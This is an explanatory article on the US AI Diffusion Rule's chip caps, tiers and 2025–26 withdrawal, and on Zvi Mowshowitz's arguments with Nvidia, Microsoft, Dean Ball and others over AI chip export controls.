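# Zvi Mowshowitz on the AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

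## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and what happened to it?

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence (AI) and related policy. In January 2025 he gave qualified support to the AI Diffusion Rule, a United States regulation that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. He defended the rule's purpose more firmly in May, when the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

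The rule's official name was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect while BIS was still collecting public comments.

### Chips and the controls before 2025

Developers train an AI model by running very large quantities of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. For the largest models this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treated compute, the computing power used in training, as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. A government that could decide where large clusters of chips go could therefore roughly decide where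 anyone could train the most advanced models. The officials' worries included offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance and help for non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons.

The United States has this leverage even though factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls also cover goods made abroad with certain American technology or tools.

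In October 2022, before the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. A year later it extended the chip controls to other countries of concern and to any company, wherever it operated, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to the controls and opened a faster route for exports to data centres it had vetted in advance.

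All of this applied to shipments, even small ones, to a limited set of destinations. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil with no such parent company could order any number of chips without a licence. BIS worried that chips sold to permitted buyers would be diverted to barred ones, and cited press reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. It also worried that clusters big enough to train frontier models, and the weights of those models, would accumulate in places with weak security.

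The rule only partly closed another loophole. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore remotely use chips in a third country without anyone shipping them to it.

### Three tiers of countries

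The AI Diffusion Rule required a BIS licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. BIS sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers soon called tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence once they signed a certification promising, among other things, not to rent companies from outside the tier enough computing power to train a frontier model. A subsidiary in a Tier 1 country, such as Germany, could not use this exception if its parent company had its headquarters outside the tier.

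Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left the strict rules for these as they were, with a presumption that it would refuse a licence. (It has since relaxed them somewhat. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200.)

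All other countries fell into Tier 2, where the rule made the biggest changes. Tier 2 included India, Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but also Poland, Switzerland and Israel. Each country, whatever its size, was capped at an installed base of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licences up to the cap and refuse any beyond it. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent if it gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

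Under an exception for small orders, a buyer in Tier 2 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence if the seller notified BIS. These orders did not count towards the cap, because BIS counted only licensed chips. The exception would have covered most universities and ordinary businesses, but it was too small for anyone assembling a large training cluster.

### The cap in chips

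TPP measures a chip's computing power, so the number of chips in a given allowance depends on the chip model. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. The official technical note, in the copy that the customs firm Gomsa (2026) circulated, gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is also the main threshold at which the controls begin.

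Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training when the rule appeared, runs at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The country cap therefore came to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips.

The law firm Perkins Coie reached the same figure in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, putting the cap at roughly 50,000 high-end processors, or 100,000 for a country that qualified for the increase. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so a country buying them would have reached its cap with fewer chips.

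### How a company could exceed the cap

BIS meant large buyers to get chips beyond a country's three-year cap of 50,000 by becoming validated end users (VEUs), companies approved in return for meeting security requirements. Chips that went to these companies did not count against the host country's cap. The requirements listed in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* cover ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services.

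The approval came in two forms. A company based in a Tier 1 country could apply to become a universal VEU, a single authorisation that let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. In exchange, it could put no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power in countries outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

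The national VEU was also open to companies from Tier 2. It gave each company an allowance for each country, which was scheduled to rise every quarter through 2026 and again at the start of 2027. BIS set these allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier, so a validated company could build a cluster as large as the leading developers had needed a year earlier.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
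|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| One national VEU in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

A hypothetical Polish data-centre company building at home without VEU status would need ordinary licences, and an order of 10,000 H100s would use up a fifth of Poland's cap. If BIS approved the company as a national VEU, it would have its own allowance. It could then hold up to 100,000 H100s in Poland by the end of 2025, twice the cap for the whole country, and more than six times the cap by 2027. A second validated company in Poland would have a separate allowance of the same size.

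If an American cloud company owned the equivalent of a million H100s and had universal status, the 7 per cent limit would let it place 70,000 of them in Poland, and the 25 per cent limit would let it place 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries together. The number it could place in Tier 2 countries would grow with its total, which would give it a reason to build in the United States and the other Tier 1 countries.

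So the national cap applied only to those who could not or would not obtain VEU status. The rule's overall strictness would have depended on how quickly BIS approved applications, which was never tested.

### The control on model weights

The second half of the rule dealt with finished models. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It would refuse licences by default for destinations outside Tier 1. The reasoning was that weights are files, so a thief who copies them once can send them anywhere, and nobody can recover every copy.

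BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. The rule also excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, and every closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

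The control covered closed models trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction, as well as those of American developers. A company based in a Tier 1 country could still keep its weights on servers in a Tier 2 country if it met security conditions. The rule restricted possession of the weights and of the machines needed to produce them, but it placed no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a customer in Jakarta could have gone on using the best American models as before.

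### The withdrawal of May 2025

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before its publication in the Federal Register. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements on stored weights.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement came in the same week as the Gulf deals, agreements to supply large numbers of American chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration's two main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Chip and cloud companies had made the first argument themselves, and the second concerned the many friendly governments placed in Tier 2. BIS called the policy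 "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

### Was the rule still law?

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. An agency cannot remove a regulation with a press release; it has to make a new rule, and BIS had not made one. This was unusual enough that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for a legal opinion.

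She asked whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The 1996 law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect, and gives Congress a period in which it can strike the rule down by a special procedure. GAO's answer, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, treated the two parts of the announcement separately.

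The GAO agreed with the Commerce Department that there was nothing to review yet about the rescission, which the department said it had only begun. According to one version of the announcement, BIS had "announced" a rescission, and according to the other, it had "initiated" one. The GAO knew of no step BIS had taken since to carry out the rescission, so the AI Diffusion Rule was still codified and legally in effect.

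The GAO concluded that the department's order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule and had to go to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that it was merely telling the public how it would use its discretion. Agencies do have such discretion, and the GAO had previously accepted changes in enforcement priorities that left people's legal duties as they were, but it found that this order suspended every duty under the AI Diffusion Rule for every company at once. The department had also weakened its argument by predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

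The decision did not bring the caps back. The GAO gives opinions but cannot make an agency enforce a regulation, and BIS kept to its policy. The decision did change the legal risk for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to pursue a violation and a later administration might take a different view of shipments made in the meantime.

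BIS removed that uncertainty in November 2026, some months after the administration withdrew a draft replacement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November and effective the same day, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and states that BIS never enforced it. Claims about how the rule's caps would have affected American or Chinese companies are therefore untested predictions.

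According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the 2025 text, including the control on model weights. It kept only an exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports. Exporters also need a licence to send these chips to a data centre in any country if they know that it will supply companies from China or another Tier 3 country with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

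## How did Mowshowitz judge the rule and the objections of Nvidia and Microsoft?

Mowshowitz first discussed the rule in the week BIS issued it, in *AI #99: Farewell to Biden* (2025), one of his newsletter's weekly round-ups of AI news. He supported it, with many reservations. He called it "an attempt to actually stop China from accessing the compute it needs", but admitted he did not know how expensive it would be or whether it would accomplish much.

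Mowshowitz had also not read the draft rule: "I can't do it, I will not be reading that," he wrote. He took its contents from press reports and two analyses. One was a sceptical essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell in his newsletter, *Programmable Mutter*. The other, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), covered the rule in far more technical detail for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry.

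Mowshowitz relied on other people's accounts of the rule, which left at least one point unsettled. He wrote that if more than a tenth of a model's training data was synthetic, or generated by another AI model, the computing power used to generate it would count towards the threshold for controlling the model's weights. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, wrote that this computing power did not count. Mowshowitz discussed Ball's account a week later without mentioning the conflict. His verdict concerned the rule's broad purpose, so neither reading would have changed it.

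### Why the old controls were failing

Mowshowitz took the case for new rules from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues compared the earlier chip controls to Swiss cheese. Traders were re-exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could rent as many chips as it liked from cloud companies abroad. Developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres in Malaysia alone, as much capacity as Meta used to serve its traffic worldwide at the start of 2024.

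Mowshowitz accepted that the new rule would impose real costs to achieve real restrictions. He reported that SemiAnalysis expected Malaysia and Singapore to lose most, since the final customer there was often ByteDance. He added that Washington would have less reason to make a deal with them than with Brazil or India.

Mowshowitz did not mention a weakness that Patel and colleagues described at some length. The exception for small orders applied to each buyer separately, so a smuggler with ten shell companies could order about 17,000 H100s a year without a licence and send them on to China. The notices to BIS would leave a paper trail, but Huawei had already used a complicated network of shell companies to get other restricted goods. Patel and colleagues doubted that the US government could prevent smugglers from doing the same with these chips.

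### Farrell's five bets

Farrell argued that the rule would work only if five bets paid off. Two of them were about technology:

- **Scaling.** Models had to keep improving as developers used more computing power, and the best models had to require the most advanced chips. Farrell noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just announced a model that seemed to match leading American ones without them.
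- **Early AGI.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, had to be close. If AGI can help to build still better AI, a short lead might become a lasting one. Farrell was confident that AGI was not close, in which case the lead would matter less and fade sooner.

The other three were about government:

- **Controls that work.** Farrell thought export controls much harder to enforce than financial sanctions. American officials can follow money through a few central systems, but nobody keeps a central record of who ships which chips to whom.
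- **Capacity.** BIS had to run a worldwide licensing scheme, and it had too few people, poor information systems and little capacity for strategic analysis.
- **Politics.** The incoming Trump administration had to want the policy.

Mowshowitz agreed that all five bets mattered, but he treated them as matters of degree and thought the rule could succeed on weaker assumptions. He set politics aside because nothing would happen either way if Trump dropped the rule. He merged the two bets on enforcement into one question, how far the United States could direct where chips go, and said he did not know the answer.

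His main disagreement was over the technology. He wrote that faster scaling and earlier AGI would make the rule more effective, but that an advantage in compute would be "strategically important in pretty much any scenario", if only for inference (running finished models). Models like o3, which OpenAI had announced the month before, give better answers when they use more computing power on a question, so a country with more chips can get better answers, and more of them, even if training methods stop improving.

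This answers Farrell's doubts about AGI well, because it needs no forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it is a weaker defence of this particular rule. Ball pointed out that the rule did not cover some very powerful chips for inference. Patel and colleagues estimated that companies had legally shipped over a million chips made for the Chinese market, such as Nvidia's H20, whose performance fell just below the controls' limits. If compute matters mostly for running models, the rule left China free to keep buying a lot of it.

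### Dean Ball's reluctant acceptance

Ball, a self-described classical liberal, disliked nearly everything about how the rule had come about. He began with late eighteenth-century Britain, where Parliament banned the export of textile machinery and forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in the British industry, went to America anyway, and Francis Cabot Lowell, an American, memorised the machines he saw in British factories. American mills caught up within a few decades. Ball feared that historians might one day conclude that the chip controls, too, had looked like protection but amounted to surrender.

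Still, he did not think the United States could turn back, because China had committed to building its own chip industry and would not stop if Washington relaxed the controls. He judged the new rule better than the old ones because it closed gaps in them, but each set of rules had created the need for the next. In under 30 months, he wrote, the government had gone from guarding a few technologies to managing the spread of AI worldwide, and no member of Congress had voted for any of it. He asked anyone with a better idea to come forward.

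In *AI #100: Meet the New Boss* (2025), Mowshowitz agreed with much of Ball's assessment. He thought that if the United States was going to control chips, it might as well do so in a way that could work, and he did not know of a better way either. He disagreed on two points. The first was how many of the rule's assumptions had to hold. Ball had listed several: that high-end chips would stay dominant and scarce, that nobody would learn to train large models on widely scattered machines, and that bigger models would remain the main route to better ones. Mowshowitz thought the rule could be worthwhile even if some of these failed, because he saw wider benefits from a lead in compute, and he referred readers to his reply to Farrell.

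The second was the danger to American chip-making, which he thought Ball "greatly overestimates". He argued that American companies would have enough demand to sell everything they could produce, and that China and others were already trying hard to compete. Ball himself had made the point about China. The claim about demand was more doubtful in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought Western buyers would "likely not" replace the lost Chinese ones, since H100 prices were falling.

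Even if Mowshowitz was right about demand, he answered only part of Ball's worry. Nvidia could sell every chip it made and still face a stronger competitor if countries that could not get enough American chips became a Chinese manufacturer's first large foreign customers. Mowshowitz acknowledged some such effect but did not try to estimate its size.

### His own complaints

Mowshowitz's longest-running complaint about the Biden administration was that it made "everything bagels", a common nickname for policies loaded with unrelated goals. In this rule, he objected to the human rights standards a company had to meet to become a validated end user, and to the limits on where each company could keep its computing power. He wanted the rule to deal only with security and keeping chips from adversaries, and hoped the Trump administration would remove the rest.

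Both parts of this are open to question. BIS officials had given mass surveillance as one of their reasons for controlling AI, so conditions on how a customer treated people were not obviously unrelated. The limits on location were even more important, because they were meant to keep most of the big American companies' computing power in Tier 1 countries. Farrell thought the most important sentence in the press reports was the one on the broader goal, that America and its allies should always have more computing power than the rest of the world. Mowshowitz had just defended nearly the same advantage against Farrell.

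He also disliked the timing. He wrote that the administration had drafted the rule without consultation and released it less than two weeks before leaving office, with important details still unclear. Enforcement would need money that Congress had not provided, and he quoted Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who wanted Congress to fund BIS "at a much higher level".

Mowshowitz took most seriously a complaint that Farrell had left out, that the rule might drive some countries and companies to work with China or hurt American allies for no good reason. He called this "the good argument against this type of regime". He had already noted that the administration had been stingy with Tier 1 places, leaving out several NATO members.

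Mowshowitz expected bargaining to reduce the damage. Like SemiAnalysis, he thought Trump would probably keep the rule, and he predicted that Tier 2 countries would then negotiate better terms, because Trump enjoyed imposing restrictions and lifting them in a deal. Trump did make deals over chips, including with the Gulf states, but he did not keep the rule.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it came out, according to Fortune (2025). When BIS announced it, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, published an unusually angry statement calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". He argued that the government had been wise to stay out of the design and sale of mainstream computers, and that the first Trump administration had shown that America wins by competing and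 by sharing its technology with the world. He said the new rule would weaken American companies abroad without improving security, and would even control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs".

Mowshowitz replied that Nvidia had not discussed any of the rule's details or mechanisms, so it was impossible to tell how valid its complaints were. That is nearly true, as Finkle did not mention the tiers, the caps or the VEU programme. His complaint about process was fair, and Mowshowitz and Ball had made similar ones. His more specific remark about gaming PCs was misleading because, as Patel and colleagues explain, BIS included an exception that let companies ship consumer gaming chips to Tier 2 countries without a licence or even a notification.

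Mowshowitz also replied that Nvidia had helped bring the rule on itself. He wrote that several times the government had told Nvidia not to sell advanced chips to China, Nvidia had worked out exactly what it could still sell without technically breaking the rules, and the government had tightened them again.

The A800 and H800 are the clearest case of Nvidia working around the export controls. In October 2022, BIS restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made these versions of its A100 and H100, with slower connections but the same computing performance. Ball recounts that Chinese companies "bought them in droves" until BIS changed its criteria a year later. Mowshowitz thought there would have been much less pressure for rules like this one if Nvidia had respected the spirit of the controls. He also accused Nvidia of deliberately ignoring evasion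 by others, but gave no evidence of what it knew.

Ball thought it unfair to demonise a company for selling a chip that complied with the law, even a badly drafted one. Nvidia's conduct also has little bearing on whether the caps were a good idea, though it may explain why officials had stopped trusting the company. BIS had already dealt with the A800 and H800 in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule was mainly about other problems, such as diversion through third countries and large clusters in places with weak security. Some of these would have existed however carefully Nvidia had behaved towards China.

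### Did Nvidia expect to lose money?

Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #100* that Nvidia had projected in its official financial statement that the rule would have no substantive impact on its bottom line. This projection seemed to undercut the company's protests.

This appears to be a mistake. He probably meant Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors that the company's chief financial officer signed on 17 January. It describes the new licensing requirement and lists the products affected, but gives no estimate of the effect on Nvidia's revenue. The words "not expected to have an impact" appear in it, but they refer to another rule, which BIS published on 16 January, about the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on their customers' designs.

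TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s SEC Filing Highlights U.S. AI Diffusion Rule’s Impact on B200, GB200* (2025) more accurately said that the filing contained no warning of material financial impact. The lack of a warning is weak evidence, especially four days after the announcement and four months before companies had to comply. TrendForce also cited a Reuters report that Nvidia earned about 56 per cent of its revenue outside the United States and that nearly half its chips went to countries the rule would restrict.

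Mowshowitz had also reported that SemiAnalysis thought the impact on Nvidia was overstated. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis did think that total chip shipments might barely fall, because buyers would build in Tier 1 countries or rent from American cloud companies. But they called the effect on Nvidia "still large in the medium term", mainly because Chinese companies would have less access to its chips.

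### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft objected later and in much more detail. On 27 February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, published *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, which asked the new administration to repair the rule. Smith wanted to keep the requirement that advanced chips go to secure, certified data centres and the restrictions on how customers could use them. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications quickly and catch smugglers. He asked the administration to abolish the caps and stop putting friendly countries in Tier 2.

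Smith's main argument was that customers in Poland, India or Switzerland who build businesses on American AI services need to be confident that enough computing power will be available in later years. If the rule put that in doubt, they would look elsewhere, and he thought the obvious alternative was China, which had spread its 5G telecommunications equipment around the world in the same way a decade earlier. Semafor's *Microsoft calls US chip curbs a ‘strategic misstep’ in global AI race* (2025) also reported his claim that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that they could not rely on the United States. A month earlier, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) had likewise warned that the limits would encourage about 150 countries to build computing systems without American chips.

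Mowshowitz is not known to have replied directly to Smith's post, but he had already conceded many of its points in January. He had named the risk of pushing countries towards China as the good argument against the rule, complained about the excluded allies and asked for better-funded enforcement. He had also foreseen trouble for foreign companies that wanted to grow but could not qualify as VEUs. Smith's worry about customers' confidence therefore counts against the rule by Mowshowitz's own standards.

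The objection is weaker as a complaint about Microsoft's own expansion. Smith wrote that he had just announced a $700 million expansion of the company's Polish data centres, and that Microsoft would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The Polish project was under 1 per cent of that sum, and with universal VEU status Microsoft could have kept up to 7 per cent of its total computing power in Poland. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but the rule seems unlikely to have stopped the project. Patel and colleagues expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to gain from the rule at the expense of smaller foreign competitors, and even called it regulatory capture.

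The two men still differed on whether to limit quantities at all. Smith's version would let a Tier 2 country host any number of American chips, as long as they were in secure data centres whose operators kept barred users out. That would meet Mowshowitz's demand for a rule confined to security, but it would not guarantee that most of the world's computing power stayed in America and allied countries. In January, Mowshowitz had not said how much of that guarantee he would give up to keep Tier 2 countries from turning to China.

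## Why did he think withdrawing the rule would weaken America's lead in AI?

Mowshowitz returned to the rule in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (14 May 2025), the day after BIS announced that it would withdraw it. He criticized the administration for dropping the rule with no sign of a replacement, and he thought its reasons rested on confusing selling AI chips with having them. He made little effort to defend the tiers and caps as BIS had written them.

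He considered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the top three AI developers in the world, at least many months ahead of any Chinese rival. DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that had alarmed Washington in January, was in his view four to six months behind even at its high point. A main cause of America's lead was that its companies could get far more of the best chips. China had better access to electricity, so if it could also get the chips, it might in time have more compute than America.

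His second premise was that chips were scarce. Nvidia could sell everything it made, well above cost, so every chip sold to an unreliable buyer left one fewer for American and allied companies. His third was that chips sold in bulk to countries with loose controls often ended up serving China, with Malaysia as the most obvious example. He concluded that America needed some enforceable rule on exports to third countries, and that it would lose the AI race by going without one.

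Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on a cap of 50,000 chips per country or on BIS's particular list of allies. Someone could accept all of its premises and still think the AI Diffusion Rule was a poor one, and his own view was close to that.

### Partner ecosystems and fast adoption

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, had argued nearly the reverse. He thought the country that spread its technology fastest and built the largest group of partners would win. He said the rule was "almost 200 pages of regulation" that made it harder for even close partners to adopt American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wanted "broad partner ecosystems using American AI stack", meaning the combination of chips, data centres, models and applications. Smith had made a similar case for Microsoft in February. Sacks went further, warning that America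 would lose unless it applied to AI Trump's promise to scrap ten regulations for each new one.

Sacks was drawing on a New York Times essay by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu. They thought China had caught up with the United States or was pulling ahead in several technologies, including frontier AI, and was better at manufacturing its inventions and getting them used. Businesses around the world might come to run on China's free open models, much as teenagers had adopted its shopping and video apps. Chinese engineers had also learned to achieve more with fewer resources under American controls. Schmidt and Xu wanted the United States to share more of its AI research, innovate faster and use AI throughout its economy.

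Mowshowitz agreed with Sacks and Krishnan on some points. He thought countries such as Mexico, Poland and Portugal probably belonged in Tier 1, and that it was reasonable to move the remaining NATO members there or into a "Tier 1.5" with light supervision. He also accepted that a simpler approach might be possible. On trade with friendly countries he wrote, "We can certainly talk price", as long as the chips stayed out of the wrong hands.

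He did not believe the administration had this in mind. When officials talked about partners, they always seemed to him to mean a few Gulf states and Malaysia, even though NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia were more trustworthy and far bigger markets. If officials were worried about alienating allies, he thought they should first address their own tariffs.

He also distinguished exporting AI services from exporting chips, since a country can use American AI services without hosting the chips that run them. He thought America should care mostly about the services. In his view, the best reason to put large data centres outside the closest allies was a shortage of power or building permits at home, which Washington could do more to fix. His distinction is a good reply to Krishnan, because the AI Diffusion Rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, but a weaker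 one to Smith, whose customers in Poland or India wanted to be sure of enough computing power in later years, wherever the chips were located.

He treated Schmidt and Xu more harshly and less fairly. He pointed out that a company that is behind loses little by giving its models away, while the leader gives its rivals something valuable. But he also summarised their view of the chip controls as the absurd argument that America should remove the disadvantage the controls imposed on China because China was managing to compete anyway. Schmidt and Xu do not call for that in any of the passages he quoted from their essay.

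### Market share or possession of compute

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted the chip controls relaxed. He made the most developed case against Mowshowitz's position a few days later in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), where he called the rule "exactly wrong for America" because it protected one layer of the AI stack, the models, and harmed all the others.

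Huang argued that AI chips are a computing platform, so more installed chips attract more developers, whose software makes the chips more useful and increases sales. In remarks reported by GamesBeat, he said that "the platform that wins the AI developers wins AI". He also said that half the world's AI researchers were Chinese, and that if they could not build on Nvidia's platform, they would build on a Chinese one, which would then spread to other countries along with the software written for it. He therefore thought that withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule was only about a tenth of the job. The rest was letting Nvidia back into China, a market he valued at $50 billion a year.

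Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes *Stratechery*, told Huang he agreed. Thompson thought Washington had its policy backwards, because it limited chips while letting China have all the chip-making equipment it wanted, and chips are harder to track than the equipment. (BIS had in fact restricted some of that equipment since 2022.) He also thought the long-run danger to Nvidia was a Chinese alternative to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

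Mowshowitz thought the race that mattered was to superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, not for chip market share. In his view, making the best chips was useful because Americans could be the ones to have them. He asked "of what use was the lead" if America could protect its share of the chip market only by selling China the chips.

He also denied that the platform would keep its users for long. AI had "remarkably little lock-in", he wrote, because customers can mostly swap one model for another and a model does not need a particular make of chip. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, from December 2025, he gave the example of Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Chinese companies could likewise train on Nvidia chips today and move to Huawei's later.

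In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang answered the Anthropic example by saying that such a move takes a lot of work and that most people use models as they come. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that the loss of efficiency was usually moderate and that AI would soon do much of the conversion. Yet in the same post, describing how Nvidia lost Anthropic's business, he wrote that Google and Amazon had invested early and got the company "locked into" their chips. Anthropic's example shows that a rich developer with excellent engineers can work across several platforms, but it is weaker evidence that a small software company in Jakarta could do the same.

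Mowshowitz allowed that if superintelligence was far off, AI would be a more ordinary technology and market share would matter more. He attributed Thompson's position to not believing in AGI. But he thought Huang was wrong even about ordinary AI, because most of the money and power would go to whoever owned the models and applications. Even if it ran on Nvidia chips, a Chinese model serving Chinese customers would do little for the American stack.

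### Would other buyers have taken every chip?

In May 2025 Mowshowitz was sure that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so each chip sold to China would leave one fewer for everybody else. He said that Western companies would happily buy even the cut-down H20 at profitable prices. If Nvidia could make more chips, selling them to China would still strengthen China but wouldn't take any from American companies.

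The evidence at the time was mixed. The administration had stopped H20 sales in April, and Huang told Thompson that Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion because of it. A company that expected to resell the chips easily in the West would have had less reason to take that write-off. In January, SemiAnalysis had also doubted that Western buyers would replace Chinese ones.

By 2026 the evidence for Mowshowitz's premise was stronger. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported in January that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for that year, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and was asking its manufacturer, TSMC, about making more. *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described analysts' concern that making more H200s would displace equal or better chips for American customers. Even Huang agreed in April that there was a shortage,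 although he thought the industry could remove any given bottleneck in two or three years. If Huang was right, the premise holds for only a few years at a time, and only while demand keeps growing faster than new factories can meet it.

Mowshowitz suggested that if Western demand ran out, the US government could buy any chips left unsold because of export rules and give them to universities, start-ups or the military. He called the cost "peanuts relative to the stakes" but offered no estimate. Huang estimated that Nvidia had lost $15 billion in H20 sales, which gives some idea of the possible cost.

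In the same passage, Mowshowitz disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares, and he disclosed this again in 2026. The shares do not explain his position, since an investor would normally want Nvidia free to sell to anyone. But he believed Nvidia could sell everything elsewhere, so by his reasoning the controls would cost him little.

### From the H20 to the H200

The argument soon moved from third countries to China itself. Mowshowitz had complained in *AI #111*, before the April ban, that the United States was starting an all-out trade war with China and still could not cut off China's supply of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 the administration said it would let H20 sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack".

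In *AI #125* Mowshowitz called the decision a very large unforced error. He objected that Lutnick's plan could work only if Nvidia sold China enough chips to meet its needs, which would give up America's most important advantage. He also argued that sales would not slow Chinese chip-makers, which had government backing and almost unlimited demand at home. The only serious argument he saw for the decision was Lutnick's claim that the United States had exchanged the H20s for access to rare earths, the metals whose supply China dominates.

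In August the government asked for 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue in return for licences. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI #129* that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. He thought the sales would substantially weaken America's position, but dismissed the claim that they alone would doom the country. At the end of the month, according to Fortune, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, and the company left China out of its sales forecast.

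The H200, which Trump approved for sale to China in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 per cent cut, was a much bigger step. Mowshowitz relied on an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that rated the chip six times as powerful as the H20 and expected no Chinese chip to surpass it before the end of 2027. He noted that DeepSeek had said a shortage of compute was holding back its models. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* cites an estimate that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink America's advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The low end is close to parity, so the effect would depend heavily on how many chips China bought.

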